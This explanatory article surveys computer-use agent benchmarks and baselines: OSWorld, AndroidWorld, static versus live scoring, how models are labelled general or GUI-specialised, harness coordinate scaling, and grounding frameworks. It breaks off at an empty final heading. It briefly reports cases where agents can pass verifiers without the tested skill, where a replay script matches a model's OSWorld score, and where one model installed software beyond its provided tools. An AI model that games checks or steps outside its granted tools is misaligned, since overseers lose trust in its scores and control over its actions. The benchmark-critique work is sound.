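# Baselines for computer-use agents: general-purpose and GUI-trained models on desktops and smartphones

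## What is a computer-use agent, and what is a baseline for one?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a written instruction by operating a computer or phone through its screen, using the clicks, taps and keystrokes a person would use. Many papers call it a GUI agent, after the graphical user interface (the windows, buttons and menus) that it operates. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a phone to propose meeting dates by email. The agent then operates the phone with simulated touches until the email is sent. The survey's definition excludes a chatbot that only explains which buttons to press, but includes a system that writes a short program to press them, because running the program changes the interface.

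A present-day computer-use agent is built around a multimodal model, a neural network that takes in text and images and produces text. Because the model only produces text, a second piece of software, the harness, operates the device. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's instruction. The model outputs an action, such as a click at a certain pixel, and the harness executes it. The harness then sends the model a new screenshot with some record of the steps so far. This repeats until the model outputs a signal that it has finished or the attempt uses up its step budget, the maximum number of model decisions the tester allows.

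*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the best-known desktop test, describes this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step *t* the device is in a state *s*ₜ, the model receives an observation *o*ₜ and outputs an action *a*ₜ, and the device moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁. At the end a reward function returns a number between 0 and 1. The process is partially observable because a screenshot doesn't show the computer's full state. A document may look finished but be unsaved, or a wrong setting may be hidden three menus down.

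### Two short tasks

One task in the OSWorld test, quoted in a review of the test by the research group Epoch AI, reads: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." A presentation is already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint, on a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one). One way to complete the task takes four decisions.

The model first has to select the second-to-last slide in the strip of thumbnails, so it outputs something like click(95, 610), where the numbers are pixel coordinates. Converting "the second-to-last thumbnail" into those coordinates is called grounding, and a model with the right plan can still click the wrong place. The harness executes the click, and the next screenshot shows that thumbnail highlighted. The model then clicks the last thumbnail while holding Shift, which selects both slides. Its third output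 is Ctrl+C followed by Ctrl+V. The next screenshot shows two more slides at the end, and the model outputs DONE, one of three special outputs that OSWorld adds to the mouse and keyboard actions. The other two are WAIT and FAIL, and FAIL is for tasks the model judges impossible.

After the agent finishes, a verifier checks whether the attempt succeeded. The verifier is a program or sometimes a judging model. In OSWorld it is a script, which for office documents typically compares the finished file with a reference copy or checks particular properties of the file. How the agent produced the file does not affect the result.

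Some agents get help with grounding from the accessibility tree, a structured text list of the elements on screen that operating systems keep for screen readers and other assistive software. An entry can give an element's type, name, text, position and size, so a model that receives the tree can read the thumbnail's position instead of estimating it from a picture. However, Xie and colleagues found that the raw tree ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and had to filter it heavily. Some applications also don't describe their buttons properly.

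The phone task comes from *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a set of 116 tasks across 20 apps on an emulated Android phone. The instruction is to send a text message with a given wording to a given number, and the benchmark draws its task details at random for each run. The agent receives a screenshot and Android's version of the accessibility tree, and it can tap, swipe, type, and press "home" or "back". From the home screen, it might tap the messaging app, start a new conversation with the number, type the message and tap the send arrow. The verifier then searches the phone's message database, not the screen, for that text addressed to that number.

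AndroidWorld also lets agents call a few functions directly, including send_text_message. An agent that used this function could pass the verifier's check without opening the messaging app, so two agents with the same score on this task may not have shown the same skill.

### Static and interactive tests

Both tasks above belong to interactive tests, in which the agent acts on a live device and the verifier checks the device's final state. A static test replaces the live device with screenshots recorded while a person did the task, each labeled with the action the person took. The model sees one screenshot at a time and predicts the next action, and a program compares the prediction with the recorded action. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) gives typical rules for phone data: a click counts as correct if it lands inside the box around the recorded target, typed text must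 match the recorded text, and a scroll must go in the recorded direction.

In the slides example, the person in the recording might have right-clicked the thumbnails and chosen a "duplicate" command. A model that outputs Ctrl+C instead scores zero for that step, even though copying and pasting would also work. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a flight booking, where a user could tap "Search Flights", type a destination into the search bar or pick an "Explore Trips" shortcut. Its annotators found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step across 508 phone tasks.

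Scoring errors compound when a task counts as complete only if every step matches. An agent that never makes a mistake but agrees with the recording on 80% of its steps would match every step of an eight-step task only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The measured gap is less extreme but still large. Im and colleagues ran one phone agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on tasks from AndroidWorld. Its success rate was 32.27% as judged by humans who read its full runs, 30.63% as measured by the live test's own verifiers, and 16.18% under single-path static scoring.

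Static tests can put systems in the wrong order, which is a more serious problem for comparisons than lowering every score by the same proportion. *GUI-Libra* (2026) analyses a single screen with three possible actions: the recorded one, an equally valid alternative and a wrong one. Suppose model A chooses the recorded action half the time and the alternative half the time, while model B chooses the recorded action 60% of the time and the wrong one 40%. Static matching would score A at 50% and B at 60%, but on a live device A would never fail at this screen and B would fail 40% of the time.

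One fix is to list several acceptable actions per step. *OpenCUA* (2025) does this by hand for 100 desktop tasks, and reports that the static step scores rise with live success rates when the live runs have a budget of 15 steps. Im and colleagues did it for phones and reached 94.72% agreement with human judges. This is an improvement, but on the most crowded screens their method scored too high, giving the same agent 47.91% where the judges gave 17.36%. Im and colleagues attribute this to the fixed recording. After any valid action, the test moves on to the next saved screenshot, which puts an agent that chose a long, awkward route back on the short one. For the same reason, no test of this kind can measure whether an agent recovers from a mistake such as opening the wrong menu, though such recovery is a large part of using a computer.

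Static tests are still used because they are repeatable and take less work to build and less time to run. By Im and colleagues' count, the checking code for AndroidWorld's 116 tasks runs to 17,458 lines, and a live run takes about five times as long as a static one. But interactive results deserve much more weight in judging which agent gets more done.

### OSWorld and its 2025 revision

OSWorld, the running example, consists of 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with applications such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite, the Thunderbird mail program and the GIMP image editor. About a quarter of the tasks (101) involve more than one application. Thirty of the 369 tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the user asks for a feature that does not exist, and an agent earns the point for these by outputting FAIL.

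Each task has a prepared starting state and a checking script. The virtual machine reverts to a saved snapshot, then a set-up program downloads the necessary files and opens the right windows, so the agent begins in the middle of somebody's work instead of at an empty desktop. Nine of the authors spent roughly 1,800 hours building these starting states and scripts, which include 134 different checking functions. Most of the tasks are short. Epoch AI cites an analysis in which the median task needs six clicks or keystrokes, and gives filling the background layer of an open image with green as an example of a task of that length.

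In the original 2024 experiments, computer science students who had not used the software before completed 72.36% of the tasks. The best model, GPT-4 working from the accessibility tree without screenshots, completed 12.24%. The best result from screenshots alone was 5.80%. Grounding was the main obstacle. In a sample of 550 failed attempts, more than three quarters involved misplaced clicks, often even though the plan was sound. By September 2026, the reported scores of several new models exceeded the human figure on the revised version of the test, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026).

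The revision dates from July 2025. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, describes about two months of repairs by some ten people in response to more than 300 reported problems. Many arose because tasks relied on live websites. Some sites had started to block automated visitors, and speedtest.net had removed the export function that one task depended on. Other problems arose during task set-up. In one task, the software pressed the "down" key eight times to place the cursor in a document, which failed whenever the document had not finished loading. Some checking scripts also rejected correct work, a flaw OSWorld shared, to a lesser degree, with static tests. For instance, an instruction to join two data files did not specify what to do with the second header row, and the repaired script accepts any sensible answer.

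The lab mostly changed the scripts and left the instructions alone where it could, to keep old and new scores close. But it published the revision at the same address and under nearly the same name. Scores from before and after July 2025 come from different tests, and papers do not always make clear which they used. Epoch AI notes that even recent work often uses just the name "OSWorld", and that the lab has since edited about another 10% of the instructions. The human score of 72.36% also comes from the unrevised tasks, so a developer's score above it may come from a different test.

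Eight of the tasks need a Google Drive account and often fail to start for network reasons. The XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page says testers may leave them out, for a total of 361 tasks, but should state which total they used. An agent that completes 258 tasks scores 69.9% out of 369 and 71.5% out of 361, and papers have claimed progress on smaller differences. OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, is a separate, much harder test, and its scores are not comparable with the original's. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page lists 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each.

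### What a baseline is for

A baseline is a simpler or older system tested on the same tasks as a new agent. If the new agent completes 40% of those tasks, the baseline's result helps show whether that is good. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as both a competitor and an experimental control, because a weak baseline can make a method look better than it is and an unfair one can make it look worse.

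By early 2025, developers were reporting high success rates for web agents on WebVoyager, a popular benchmark. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these agents on new tasks on live websites, had people judge the results, and included SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Many of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 and OpenAI's Operator. Without SeeAct as a baseline, the agents' lower scores on the new tasks would have shown only that those tasks were harder.

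A baseline can also test the benchmark itself. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a script that replays the clicks and keystrokes from a leading model's successful runs on OSWorld, without taking any input from the screen. The script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On the paper's own phone benchmark, where the data, colours and opening screen vary from run to run, the model scored 45.7% and the script 6.9%. These results do not prove that any model has memorised OSWorld, but a high score there is not enough to rule out memorisation.

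Papers that introduce a benchmark usually report scores for a selection of existing models, to show how hard the benchmark is, and a human score, to show that the tasks are possible. Much of the evidence about different kinds of agent comes from these results, but the scores are not always comparable. Work on AI agents that do machine-learning research has been stricter about comparisons. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), the baseline gets the same hardware, time limit and evaluator as the agent's version, so only the code differs. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) distinguishes "matched baselines", which share a controlled set-up, from "contextual references", which may differ in model, harness or reporting. By that standard, many rows on computer-use leaderboards are contextual references. The closest equivalent to a matched baseline for GUI training is the same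 model before that training, run in the same harness with the same step budget.

Papers on computer-use agents classify their baselines by training and by device. General-purpose models can operate a screen as one use among many, while specialised models were trained mainly for that job. The device is either a desktop computer or a smartphone. Either kind of model can be a baseline on either device, and a model's rank on one device is weak evidence about its rank on the other.

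## How do papers sort agents into general-purpose and specialised?

Xie and colleagues sort the entries on the OSWorld leaderboard into three classes. They define a general model as one with broad abilities, such as conversation and writing code, that can also use a computer when prompted. A specialised model is one trained specifically as a computer-use agent. Its developer does not aim for other abilities or emphasise them in its report. An agentic framework arranges one or more models of either kind in a structured workflow. Commonly, a GPT model from OpenAI plans the steps and another model, the grounder, locates the targets. In the slides task, the planner might write "select the last two thumbnails" and the grounder would supply the coordinates.

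These definitions combine several criteria. A system is classed as a framework by how its parts fit together. A model is classed as general or specialised by the purpose of its training, what else it can do, and what its developer chose to write about. These three criteria usually give the same result, but they can conflict when a developer trains a general model further on computer-use tasks and then publishes its scores in mathematics and chart reading as well. That model is specialised by the purpose of its latest training but general by its abilities. The definition of a general model also allows training on screens.

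The company Yutori publishes a copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard that lists the class of every entry. The August 2026 version, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), gives no reasons for the classes, so readers have to work them out from the developers' own papers.

### Groupings in other papers

Most papers that test computer-use agents sort their baselines into two groups, general-purpose and specialised, and put frameworks in one of them instead of in a third group. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 181 office-style tasks on Windows, compares "general-purpose" models with "GUI-specialized" agents. The general-purpose group contains two versions of Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus. The specialised group contains Agent S3 and the UiPath Screen Agent. Both are frameworks, and the OSWorld leaderboard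 classes them as such.

Li and colleagues ran both frameworks, Agent S3 and the UiPath agent, with Gemini 3 Flash, a model from the general group. They also ran Agent S3 with Qwen3-VL-Plus. A small GUI-trained model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, did the grounding. Without a framework, Gemini 3 Flash completed 17.13% of the tasks using only screenshots. It completed the same share inside Agent S3 and 4.64% inside the UiPath agent. Qwen3-VL-Plus rose from 0.55% without a framework to 7.18% inside Agent S3. These results compare a model with the same model in a framework, so the experiment did not test whether GUI training helps. Reading "GUI-specialized" as "trained on GUI data" would make the Gemini results look like evidence that such training is useless or harmful.

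Alibaba's MAI-UI team, in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), compares its agent with three groups: proprietary frontier models, open-weight foundation models and specialised GUI agents. (A model has open weights if its developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, for anyone to download.) The first two groups are defined by access and the third by training, so an open-weight model trained for GUI work would fit two of them. For one of its phone tests, the team merges the proprietary and open-weight groups into "general-purpose" models, while its desktop results list all the baselines together.

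In *UI-Mate* (2026), Tencent's researchers also group the baselines differently from one test to the next. They divide them into general-purpose models and specialised agents for OSWorld-Verified and a Windows benchmark, but into closed-weight and open-weight models for their own set of office tasks. They count an agent as specialised if it was "explicitly trained or adapted" to operate graphical interfaces. They warn that the systems differ in architecture, training data and the software around the model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of specialisation.

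The make-up of their groups shows how much that warning matters. In the OSWorld-Verified comparison, the specialised agents have 7, 9 and 32 billion parameters, while the general group includes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, with a trillion. UI-TARS-1.5, the smallest specialised agent, was already on the OSWorld leaderboard in July 2025, whereas the general-purpose GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 date from 2026. Any gap between the two groups' scores therefore partly reflects model size and age. The groups are also related, since one specialised agent, ScaleCUA-Qwen3.5-9B, is a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, which Tencent's researchers list as general-purpose.

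Surveys tend to sort agents by how they are built rather than by whether they are general-purpose or specialised. Li and Huang (2025), in *A Survey on GUI Agents with Foundation Models Enhanced by Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three methods. Prompt-based methods give an existing model written instructions without changing its parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on recorded screens paired with the correct actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks, and training makes the choices that earned a reward more likely.

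This taxonomy is useful because a builder's method is usually easy to establish, whereas "general" is a matter of degree. But one agent can combine several methods. ByteDance used both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for UI-TARS-2, and the version of Agent S3 that Li and colleagues ran combines a prompted planner with a fine-tuned grounder. More importantly, the taxonomy covers only what the agent's builder did. An agent still counts as prompt-based if its builder prompts a model that another company had already trained on thousands of computer-use tasks.

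### Systems with conflicting labels

Papers disagree most clearly about how to classify EvoCUA, a model from the Chinese company Meituan and three universities. In *EvoCUA*, Xue, Peng and colleagues (2026) further trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models (and, for some versions, OpenCUA) on computer-use tasks. They call the result a "native computer use agent" but list it as "General" in their results, and the OSWorld leaderboard also lists it as a general model. Tencent's researchers place it among specialised agents, and Alibaba's MAI-UI team places it among "GUI-specialized models".

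EvoCUA-8B and Step-GUI-8B should have the same label, and "specialised" seems the better one because their added training was mostly for computer use. Both started from Qwen3-VL-8B and then went through GUI training, yet the results table lists Step-GUI-8B as specialised and EvoCUA-8B as general. Xue, Peng and colleagues themselves rely on the identical starting point when they compare the two models to argue that their training method is better. The case for calling EvoCUA general is that they also tested it on five benchmarks unrelated to operating a computer, including university-level exam questions and mathematics with diagrams. Their report therefore emphasises other abilities, which reports on specialised models don't do under the OSWorld definition.

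The choice affects what a leaderboard appears to show. Take the single-model entries in Yutori's copy dated up to 6 January 2026, leaving out those that used the accessibility tree or wrote code to act. The best general model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 62.9%, and the best specialised one was DeepMiner-Mano-72B, at 53.9%, so general models led by 9.0 points. Counting EvoCUA as specialised, at 56.7%, reduces the lead to 6.2 points. Nearly a third of the gap disappears without any agent completing a different task. (EvoCUA also had a budget of only 50 steps, against 100 for the other two.)

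ByteDance's UI-TARS series has been classified as both general and specialised. Yutori lists UI-TARS-250705, dated September 2025, as a general model with a score of 41.8%, and UI-TARS-2-2509, dated October 2025, as a specialised one with 53.1%, though both entries link to the same technical report. Tencent's researchers also classify UI-TARS-2 as specialised, while Xue, Peng and colleagues call it general.

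The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which they all rely on, supports classifying the model as either general-purpose or specialised. It calls the model "GUI-centered", which sounds specialised. But ByteDance's researchers started from Seed1.6, the company's general model, and mixed conversation and reasoning data into the further training. Data on agent tasks made up a small fraction of the stage meant to teach broad knowledge and a much larger share of the fine-tuning. The researchers also found that reinforcement learning on general tasks improved the model's work as an agent. With access to a terminal and other tools, UI-TARS-2 scored 68.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 29.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Under the OSWorld definition, other abilities should be out of scope for a specialised model, but ByteDance advertises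 them for UI-TARS-2.

The OSWorld team classifies individual models rather than companies. It classes OpenAI's computer-use-preview as specialised and OpenAI's o3 as general. With 50 steps, computer-use-preview completed 31.3% of the tasks and o3 completed 17.2%. Shorthand such as "OpenAI's agent" or "the Claude baseline" can therefore be misleading. In the leaderboard's results from July 2025, Anthropic's entries are all general models, so a comparison between the two companies may involve one class or both, depending on which OpenAI model the writer picked. By August 2026, the OpenAI baseline in Tencent's OSWorld comparison was GPT-5.5, in the general-purpose group.

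### What "out of the box" leaves out

Testers usually run a general-purpose baseline out of the box, or zero-shot, meaning that they prompt the model as released, with no further training and no worked examples. The model may still have been taught to operate a screen before its release, as at least one major family of general models was.

Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is a general model by any of the definitions above. It answers questions about photographs, solves mathematics problems, writes code and follows long videos. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) also describes collecting and generating "large-scale, cross-platform data" from desktop, mobile and web interfaces. The developers used some of this data to train the model to read a screen, with tasks such as describing an element, captioning a whole interface in detail and locating its many parts. The rest consisted of multi-step trajectories,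 which are full records of attempts at a task. An automated system produced the trajectories, and people audited a portion. The developers then added written reasoning to improve the model's planning and its ability to notice and correct its mistakes.

So a tester who runs Qwen3-VL "zero-shot" on OSWorld adds no GUI training, but the developer has already trained the model on similar GUI material.

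Other parts of the training probably help as well, though they would not be classed as computer-use training. The developers trained Qwen3-VL to point at objects in ordinary photographs and to give positions on a scale from 0 to 1000, so that its answers would work across image sizes. Pointing at a cup requires much the same output as pointing at a "Save" button. The coding data included screenshots of interfaces to convert into web-page code, which requires the model to identify the buttons and menus. The boundary of GUI data is therefore unclear, and a developer could truthfully say that a model was trained on little GUI data even if it was trained on a great deal of closely related material.

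This changes what some common comparisons measure. Xue, Peng and colleagues report 41.0% on OSWorld-Verified for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 56.7% for the EvoCUA model they made from it. Qwen3-VL had already received some GUI training, so the 15.7-point difference estimates what further training added. That is often what a reader wants to know, but it doesn't measure the total value of GUI training.

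The same table shows a larger gap between two general models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, from the previous generation, scored 5.9%, which is 35.1 points below Qwen3-VL with the same 100-step budget. That is more than twice the gap between Qwen3-VL and EvoCUA. It is unclear how much of the difference came from GUI data, because the generations differ in many other ways and the newer model was a version that reasons at length before answering. Still, when a comparison uses "a general Qwen model" as the untrained baseline, the result depends heavily on which generation is chosen.

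The training steps no longer separate the classes either. Xue, Peng and colleagues generated tasks together with programs to check them, ran agents on those tasks in virtual machines, and kept successful attempts as training data. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes nearly the same stages: expanding a collection of real tasks, running agents on them in live environments and filtering the attempts by outcome. The Sage developers first built up general perception and grounding with single-step exercises, then moved to long tasks. A reader who knows only that a developer generated tasks and trained on verified successes therefore can't tell whether the product is a general model with computer use included or a dedicated agent. The proportions matter more, and developers are often vague about them.

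Alibaba's account of Qwen3-VL gives figures for the science and mathematics data, including over 60 million school and undergraduate exercises and more than 12 million worked reasoning samples with images. Its description of the agent training says only that the GUI data is "large-scale". It doesn't give the number of trajectories, their share of the total, or the applications they covered, so nobody outside the company can tell how closely the training data resembled OSWorld's tasks in, say, LibreOffice.

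Comparison tables are even less informative. The tables by Tencent's and Alibaba's researchers list Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro with a size or the words "closed-source", then a score, but have no entry for GUI training. Tencent's researchers describe their general-purpose group as a reference for abilities that "emerge from broadly trained multimodal models". "Emerge" suggests that the models learned computer use without anyone aiming for it. That claim would need evidence for the two later Qwen models in the group, given what Alibaba did for Qwen3-VL. For the other models, being in the general-purpose group doesn't show whether their developers trained them on screens.

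### Four facts behind a label

The labels "general" and "specialised" each combine several facts that a reader could check separately: what GUI training the system received, what other abilities it kept, whether it is one model or a framework, and whether its weights are open. The table lists these facts for four systems discussed above. The Agent S3 entry describes one of the versions in WindowsWorld.

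| System | GUI training | Other abilities | Structure | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Yes, as one part of broad training | Broad | Single model | Open |
| EvoCUA-32B | Qwen3-VL's, plus a further round for computer use | Reduced: 68.1 on MMMU exam questions, down from 78.1 | Single model | Open |
| UI-TARS-2 | Yes, with agent tasks a large share of fine-tuning | Software repair and web research, with tools | Single model | Closed |
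| Agent S3 with Gemini 3 Flash | Yes for the grounder; not stated for Gemini | None reported for the framework | Framework | Closed planner, open grounder |

GUI training and other abilities should have separate columns because more GUI training does not necessarily weaken a model's other abilities. Alibaba's MAI-UI team trained Qwen-UI-Agent intensively on phones, desktops and websites, then compared it with Qwen3.5-27B, which the team treats as its base model. Qwen-UI-Agent scored 72.4 on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the exam test in the table, against 73.5 for Qwen3.5-27B. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, it scored 50.1 against 41.1. The team describes it as broadly capable and not "narrow GUI-only". It is as specialised as EvoCUA in the purpose of its training, but it would pass the OSWorld team's test for a general model more easily.

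A framework can combine models with different training, so each component has to be classified separately as general-purpose or GUI-trained. Agent S3, for example, lets developers replace the planner without changing the grounder. A score for Agent S3 therefore means little without the names of its models. In WindowsWorld, replacing Qwen3-VL-Plus with Gemini 3 Flash as the planner raised the score from 7.18% to 17.13%.

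Open weights don't indicate how well a system operates a computer, but they determine who can check other claims about it. For the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, the MAI-UI team itself ran EvoCUA-32B and OpenCUA-72B on 13 tests of general and agent abilities. Outsiders can also train an open model further and measure the change. EvoCUA was made this way, but outsiders can't do the same with UI-TARS-2, whose weights aren't open.

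Papers are not always clear even about whether a model's weights are open. The MAI-UI team gives a parameter count for Alibaba's own Qwen 3.7 Plus in one table, marks it as closed-source in others, and discusses it alongside open-weight models in the text.

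## How does a general-purpose model operate a screen without further training?

To run a general-purpose model without further training, a tester writes a prompt that describes the device and connects the model to a harness. Two testers can do this differently and get different scores from the same model. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial performance drops when a model moves from a harness customised for it to another.

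### From the prompt to the click

The system prompt is the fixed text a model receives before the task. In *GTA1*, Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025) print the whole system prompt they gave OpenAI's o3 for OSWorld. It describes an Ubuntu computer with a 1920 by 1080 screen and lists 13 functions the model may call, such as click, scroll, hotkey and wait. At each step the model must describe the screenshot, reason about its progress, and then output exactly one line of Python that calls one function. The prompt also advises the model to use keyboard shortcuts where possible, not to repeat an action that had no effect, and to save every modified file before finishing.

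The advice about saving raises scores on OSWorld, where the verifier often inspects the saved file. A model used without further training can still be given tips that suit the test. Savarese and colleagues also wrote a separate prompt for GPT-5 that asks it to start with a checklist of three to seven sub-tasks. Any difference between their o3 and GPT-5 scores therefore reflects the prompts as well as the models.

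Companies that sell computer use as a feature supply part of this set-up. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* adds its own system prompt and offers 17 actions. Testers don't have to describe the format of these actions, because it is "built into Claude's model", presumably through training.

The list of actions depends on the device. Google's *Computer Use* offers Gemini models 17 actions on a desktop and 10 on a phone. On a phone, the model can open an app by name or press and hold a spot on the screen, but it can't right-click. When a tool has no phone version, the tester has to adapt the desktop version. To run Claude's desktop tool on an Android phone, Google listed 11 actions as unavailable in the prompt and added four, including go_home and go_back.

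In a typical exchange from Google's documentation, the harness sends the model a screenshot and the user's instruction, which begins "Find a flight from SF to Hawaii on Jun 30th". The model replies with a call to the function click, with x = 450, y = 120 and the stated intent "Click the search box to type the destination."

These numbers are not pixels. Gemini gives positions on a scale from 0 to 999 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen, and the harness has to convert them. Google's sample code divides by 1000, multiplies by the screen's width or height and rounds down. On a 1920 by 1080 screen:

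- x: 450 ÷ 1000 × 1920 = 864
- y: 120 ÷ 1000 × 1080 = 129.6, rounded down to 129

The harness then clicks at pixel (864, 129). If it treated the model's numbers as pixels, it would click 414 pixels too far left, and the model would appear to be bad at locating targets.

Claude instead gives positions in pixels of the screenshot it received, which may be smaller than the screen. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) recommends that developers shrink screenshots before sending them. The Claude 4.6 models accept images of up to 1.15 million pixels, and a 1920 by 1080 screenshot has about 2.07 million. If a tester sends the full-size screenshot, Anthropic's servers shrink it without notice. The harness still applies Claude's positions to the original image, so the clicks miss.

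The remedy is to shrink the screenshot and scale the model's coordinates back up. For example, if a 1920-by-1080 screen is shrunk to 1280 by 720, the coordinates are multiplied by 1.5, so a click at (576, 86) on the small image lands at (864, 129) on the screen. Shrinking loses detail, though. A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840-pixel-wide screen is only about 5 pixels wide at 1280 by 720. Claude Opus 4.7 accepts images of up to 3.75 million pixels, so its screenshots need less shrinking. If a paper doesn't give its screenshot size, readers can't tell whether a Claude baseline scored poorly because of the model or because of the screenshots.

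The harness next reads the action out of the model's reply and executes it. Savarese and colleagues allowed one action per reply, but Claude often returns several, such as a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. OpenAI's *Computer use* describes a similar list of actions in each reply. When replies contain several actions, a budget of 100 replies can allow well over 100 actions.

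After each reply, the harness sends the model a new screenshot and some history. The tester decides how many old screenshots to include. More of them can help the model keep track of the task, but each image adds many tokens, so *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares runs with zero, one, four and eight.

Finally, the harness needs a rule for stopping. In the loops that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, the attempt ends when the model replies without requesting an action, and Anthropic's sample code also sets a maximum number of rounds. Savarese and colleagues instead required o3 to call either done or fail by step 100. On OSWorld's impossible tasks, a harness that treated every reply without an action as DONE instead of FAIL would lose the points, even if the model had correctly explained why the task was impossible.

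### Help with finding the target

The multimodal models of 2023 could often describe a button but not give its position. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) addressed this by drawing marks, such as numbers, on regions of the image before the model receives it. In the slides task, the last two thumbnails might be numbered 14 and 15. The model outputs "click 14", and the harness looks up where it drew that number. The model therefore reads a label instead of estimating a position. But another program has to find the regions first, and the model can't choose a button that this program missed.

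Several early prompted agents worked this way. Tencent's AppAgent, from December 2023, put numbers on the elements of Android screens and had GPT-4V choose among them. Microsoft's UFO did much the same for Windows programs in early 2024. Both got the elements' positions from the operating system. By late 2024, Agent S, an agent framework using GPT-4o, completed 20.6% of the original OSWorld tasks in 15 steps.

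The accessibility tree also supplies the positions of screen elements, but few leading desktop agents still use it. Nearly all the high-scoring entries in the August 2026 leaderboard copied by Yutori do without it.

A newer aid lets Claude zoom in on one region of the screen at full resolution, which makes small text and icons legible, and then give the click's position on the full screenshot. Anthropic recommends this for crowded interfaces. The company also tried cutting screenshots into tiles and drawing a coordinate grid over them, but found no consistent improvement in Claude's clicks. A grid helps less than numbered elements because the model still has to estimate where the target lies between the lines.

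### Adding a grounding model

The most influential aid has been a separate grounding model, which turns the planner's description of a target into coordinates. The harness sends the grounding model this description and the current screenshot, but skips this step for keyboard shortcuts.

OpenAI's o3 shows how much such additions can matter, because the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard lists it both alone and as the planner in several frameworks.

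| System | Success rate, 50 steps | Success rate, 100 steps | May issue code |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 17.2% | 23.0% | No |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 50.6% | 51.0% | No |
| o3 in GTA1 | 48.6% | 53.1% | Yes |
| o3 in Agent S2.5 | 54.2% | 56.0% | No |

*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) introduced Jedi-7B, a grounding model with seven billion parameters. With its help, o3's score more than doubled, rising by 28 points. In 15 steps, the pair completed 42.4% of the tasks, far more than o3 alone completed in 100. This suggests that o3 often chose the right element to click but failed to locate it on the screen. The leaderboard doesn't show whether both runs used the same prompt, so grounding may not account for the whole gain.

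GTA1 keeps the division between planner and grounding model, but at every step the planner proposes eight next actions and a judging model, which can be the planner itself, picks one. Savarese and colleagues tested this on the original OSWorld at 100 steps, and the score rose from 43.4% with one proposal to 45.2% with eight. They trained their own grounding model, starting from ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

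GTA1 can also issue code. One function in its prompt, set_cell_values, writes values into a spreadsheet without clicking. Even so, GTA1 beat the simpler Jedi pairing by only 2.1 points at 100 steps and trailed it by 2.0 points at 50. Each figure comes from a single run, so these results don't establish which is better.

The GTA1 results are more informative about the two components. The table below gives GTA1's OSWorld-Verified scores at 100 steps with two planners and two sizes of grounding model.

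| Grounding model | o3 as planner | GPT-5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 53.1% | 61.0% |
| GTA1-32B | 55.4% | 63.4% |

The larger grounding model added a little over two points, while using GPT-5 as the planner, with its own prompt, added about eight. Once a framework had a competent grounding model, a better planner raised the score more than a better grounding model did.

Agent S2.5, which scored highest of the four o3 entries, belongs to a series of frameworks by the company Simular. Its predecessor, Agent S2, divided planning between a manager, which set subgoals, and a worker, which carried them out. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) removed the manager. With GPT-5, Agent S2's score rose from 48.8% to 57.9%, and model calls per task fell from about 74 to 41. The researchers argue that recent models can maintain a short plan without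 a manager, and that fixed subgoals go out of date as the screen changes. Agent S2.5 scored 58.4% with GPT-5, so the same simplification probably explains much of its performance.

Agent S3 leaves out the manager and adds a coding agent. When a task involves calculations or bulk edits, the planner can hand it to this agent, which writes and runs Python or shell commands for up to 20 rounds. The planner then receives a summary and checks the result on the screen. Adding the coding agent raised the GPT-5 score from 57.9% to 62.6%.

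Such scores are harder to interpret as evidence of skill with a screen because agents can complete some tasks with code. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts could replace much of the clicking in another 30%. A framework with a coding agent may therefore beat a bare model by avoiding the interface. But a model without a coding tool may also use code. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing spreadsheet software for Python to complete a task, even though its set-up included no such tool.

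### Choosing among ten attempts

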